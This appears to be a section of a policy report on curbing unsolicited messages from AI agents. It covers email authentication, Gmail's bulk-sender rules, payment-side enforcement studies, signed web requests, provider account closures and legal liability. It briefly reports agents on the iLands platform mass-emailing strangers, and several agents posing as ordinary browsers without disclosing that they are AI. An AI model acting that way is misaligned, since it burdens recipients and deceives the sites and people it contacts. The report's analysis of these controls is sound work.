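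Herr and Levine (2025), in *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, warn that a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the message, not that it is safe or wanted. But a provider can now keep a record of complaints against a domain, knowing that forged messages haven't added to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, moved DMARC onto its standards track in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

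### Google's rules for bulk senders

An email standard has little effect until providers refuse mail that doesn't meet it. Since February 2024, Google has set conditions for senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says these senders must use all three standards, offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%. If that share exceeds 0.3%, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages, Google stops helping them with delivery problems. A domain that reaches the 5,000-message threshold even once permanently counts as a bulk sender. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that doesn't comply.

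Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's own figures on the effect of the rules. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. These figures measure compliance with the standards, not the drop in spam. When Google announced the rules in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, it said it was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year. Even if every missing message had been junk, the drop in unauthenticated mail would be about 5% of that total.

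Google's rules for email senders would give a shop's agent less protection than they give a person with a Gmail account. They don't cover mail sent to Google Workspace, the version that businesses use. They also rely on people to report junk. If an agent discards junk without reporting it, Google gets no complaint to count against the sender. An agent that reported the junk it found would help other recipients, though an attacker could then set up mailboxes to report a rival's mail as junk.

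A determined sender can stay under the threshold by sending 4,900 messages a day from each of 100 domains, although Google's ordinary filters may still catch them. A platform that gives all its agents addresses at one domain would reach the threshold quickly. If the 70,000 agents on iLands shared a domain, they would reach it on any day when 5,000 of them each sent one message.

Small senders seem to get more leniency. In the email that Schneier published, Tenner reported that Google and Proton accepted its mail even though its server had no reverse DNS record, which links an internet address back to a name. A smaller mail host refused a message because the record was missing. Google's rules also list a missing record as grounds for rejection, but an agent that sends only seven messages is not a bulk sender.

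Anti-spam law requires less than Google does. The main American statute, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, lets a business email strangers until they opt out. According to a notice from the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, every commercial email must state clearly that it is an advertisement, offer a way to decline further messages, and include a valid postal address. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action* describes a $2.95 million settlement with the company Verkada, which the FTC called its largest under the act. Verkada was accused of sending too many emails, with no working opt-out and no postal address.

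### Cutting off the money

Spam that sells something needs a website, a supplier and a bank. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part that spammers would find hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited the sites behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. The 76 purchases for which they obtained bank details went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That figure assumes that each sales programme used a single bank, which the test purchases nearly always confirmed.

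A spammer could replace a blocked domain for under a dollar and rent a new server for about $30 a month. But opening a new merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, took days or weeks. Few banks wanted spammers as customers, and those that accepted them held back part of their revenue in case of refunds and fines.

Brand owners soon tested the idea by buying counterfeit goods, using the card transaction to identify the seller's bank, and complaining to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that nearly every account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The next table shows what happened when the researchers tried to buy from a programme again after one of its accounts went out of use.

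| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints usually forced a seller to change banks, and the seller could lose more than $1 million in held-back revenue. Complaints didn't make pharmacies any more likely to stop selling, but software sellers did stop more often. Although the table covers only 16 software sellers' accounts, other evidence supports this finding. After one large software maker had complained about every programme in the trade, and then about each new account the programmes opened, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programmes had closed.

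The surviving pharmacies tried to keep investigators out by phoning new customers or asking them for scanned ID. This drove away real buyers too. One advertiser said that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied a service that attacked websites for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch with it.

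Agents that sell services by email could be just as vulnerable, particularly if their platform collects payments through a single merchant account. Nobody seems to have tried a campaign like the software maker's against them. Such a campaign might work less well when the buyer is an agent. People didn't want the trouble of learning to use Bitcoin, but an agent whose software already supports x402 can pay in digital currency as easily as by card. The company that settles those payments could refuse a seller, though the seller might find another company. Closing merchant accounts also wouldn't stop attackers who send prompt injections or just want to bury a competitor's enquiries, because they don't need a merchant account.

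### Signed requests on the web

Many agents reach strangers through contact forms and forums rather than email. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their internet address or by the name their software gives, but anyone can copy the name, and customers of a cloud company share its addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a replacement, often called Web Bot Auth, that works much like DKIM:

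1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the web address and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site can then count, limit or block requests under that web address.

The basic signature covers the site's name but not the message's text. Someone who captures a signed request could therefore send different text to the same site under the agent's name until the signature expires. The agent can prevent this by also signing a digital fingerprint of the text. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, recommends about one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*.

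Cloudflare already checks these signatures for its customers, but few agents send them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. The standard was still a draft in September 2026, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on unwanted messages.

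A valid signature, like any use of a cryptographic key, doesn't show who runs an agent, and a simple script can produce one too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. Meunier and Major accept that an operator can abandon one web address and start again at another. They designed the system for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, so a site still needs a rule for newcomers.

Signatures can also be too coarse. ChatGPT Agent's signature shows only that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, so a site that blocks it because of one spammer also blocks everyone else who uses the agent. OpenAI is much better placed than the site to find the spammer.

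### Limits set by hosts and model providers

A platform that runs agents can see what all of them send. The clearest measured example of a host using this visibility is Moltbook's clean-up in February 2026, which removed most of the site's spam within a week. Nobody has published figures on whether the iLands emails became less frequent after the company added an unsubscribe link.

A limit on each agent would not have helped iLands' recipients much. If 70,000 agents each sent one email a week, they would still send 10,000 a day, and many could pick the same person. Jeff Sebo received some of his emails within half an hour of each other, and Koebler received three more within a few hours of starting to write about them. The platform would need to limit how many emails each person receives from all its agents combined, as suggested earlier.

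A model provider can see agents that operate on many platforms. A sender who uses a model to personalize every message has to call it each time, which gives the provider more chances to notice the campaign than a single call to write a template would. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic close accounts that break their rules and publish reports on some of these cases. The reports don't show how much unwanted mail the closures prevented.

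The effect of closing a sender's account depends on how quickly the provider acts. Suppose a replacement account costs $1. If each account lasts for 10,000 messages, closures add only 0.01 cents to the 0.38 cents the sender already pays per message. If each lasts for 100 messages, they add a full cent, which makes the campaign more than three times as expensive. But a provider that acts within 100 messages will also close some honest accounts, because it can read the pitch but doesn't know whether the recipient asked for one. Complaint figures from mail providers would help it tell the difference.

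Senders can avoid this control by downloading a model and running it on computers they own or rent. The model's developer then has no account to close and can't see what the model writes. Senders lose little by switching, because a plausible sales pitch doesn't require the most capable model. If a sender uses a downloadable model through a hosting company, that company can still close the account. A sender with its own hardware still has to deliver messages and collect money, so mail providers, websites and payment companies can act against it whichever model it uses.

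### Who answers for an email that an agent decided to send

Under existing rules, a business that deployed an agent would have a weak defence if it said, as iLands' founder did, that nobody had directed the emails. According to the FTC's guide to the CAN-SPAM Act, businesses can't contract away their responsibility by hiring someone else to do their email marketing. Both the company promoted in a message and the company that sends it may be held responsible. A business that lets software choose the recipients is unlikely to be treated more leniently than one that hires a marketing firm.

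The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, issued guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026, according to SCL's *When AI Acts*. Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future* summarises the CMA's position as being that a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does. SCL distinguishes a tool that drafts an email for a person to review, which only assists that person, from an agent that sends the email, which triggers consumer and data protection law.

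The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar view in January. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, quotes its report as saying that AI agency does not remove an organisation's responsibility for processing personal data. An agent that researches a stranger before writing to them is processing personal data. The ICO also enforces the UK's rules on electronic marketing, and ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026) promises to work with developers during the year so that they know what the law requires. The ICO doesn't seem to have issued guidance on how the marketing rules apply to messages that an agent decides to send.

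Companies less directly involved in sending a message are harder to hold responsible. A U.S. Code provision on emails with false sender information can make a supplier of goods or services liable for a customer's violation, but only if the supplier owns more than half of the customer's business, or knows that the illegal emails promote its goods and expects to profit from this. A model provider would rarely meet either condition. The provision would probably not apply to the iLands agents' emails, since the agents generally said what they were.

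Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam?* describes private class actions in California that go further, seeking $1,000 per email from any company that benefits from spam, even if it didn't send the message. If courts accept that theory, 40 unlawful emails to one person could cost a company $40,000, far more than the agents could plausibly earn from them.

The FTC's disclosure rules cover only commercial email, so they wouldn't apply to an agent that wrote to Sebo just to ask about consciousness. They would apply to an agent offering paid research, and whoever set up the agent would be the obvious person to hold responsible. But if 70,000 people each have an agent that sends a few emails, no regulator will pursue them all. The platform is the only practical target, but its legal responsibility is the least clear. No regulator appears to have brought a case over emails that an AI agent chose to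 send.

### Gatekeepers, and senders who move elsewhere

Shared controls give a few companies a lot of power over who can reach whom. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that Cloudflare carries more than 16% of internet traffic and since July 2025 has blocked AI crawlers unless a site allows them. They argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and that sites should use identification and rate limits instead of blanket blocks. That would suit a shopper whose agent compares prices, but limits on each agent would not have stopped the iLands emails.

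Any operator can publish a key for Web Bot Auth without asking permission, so it doesn't have to favour large companies. The greater risk to newcomers comes from the lists that companies build on top of it, such as Cloudflare's register of recognised agents, if sites begin to refuse agents that aren't listed. The draft's two editors work for Cloudflare and Google. Google also sells AI models and runs one of the largest mail services, so it would have an interest in trusting its own agents more than a rival's.

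Payment companies have even less public oversight. Bridy (2015), in *Internet Payment Blockades*, explains that copyright and trademark owners failed to get a law or court ruling that would make Visa and Mastercard police counterfeit sales, but got a voluntary agreement with help from the White House. The agreement let the card networks act much faster than a court, but a merchant who loses an account by mistake has fewer protections than a defendant in court would have.

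Clear rules reduce this danger. Gmail tells a rejected bulk sender which requirement it failed, and an honest newcomer can fix a missing signature in an afternoon. This explanation gives spammers little help because it doesn't reveal how Gmail judges a message's wording. An honest sender whose message is wrongly filtered for its wording gets no such explanation.

Senders who lose one service often find another. Most of the pharmacies in McCoy and colleagues' data found a new bank. The second agent that wrote to Schneier couldn't deliver mail to most providers from its own server, so it relayed its message through a different company. Closing accounts therefore works best where alternatives are few and slow to obtain, as merchant accounts were in 2011. A sender can move an agent between many hosts and models in minutes. But a sender can't change which mail provider its recipient uses, so that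 provider can keep enforcing its rules wherever the sender moves.
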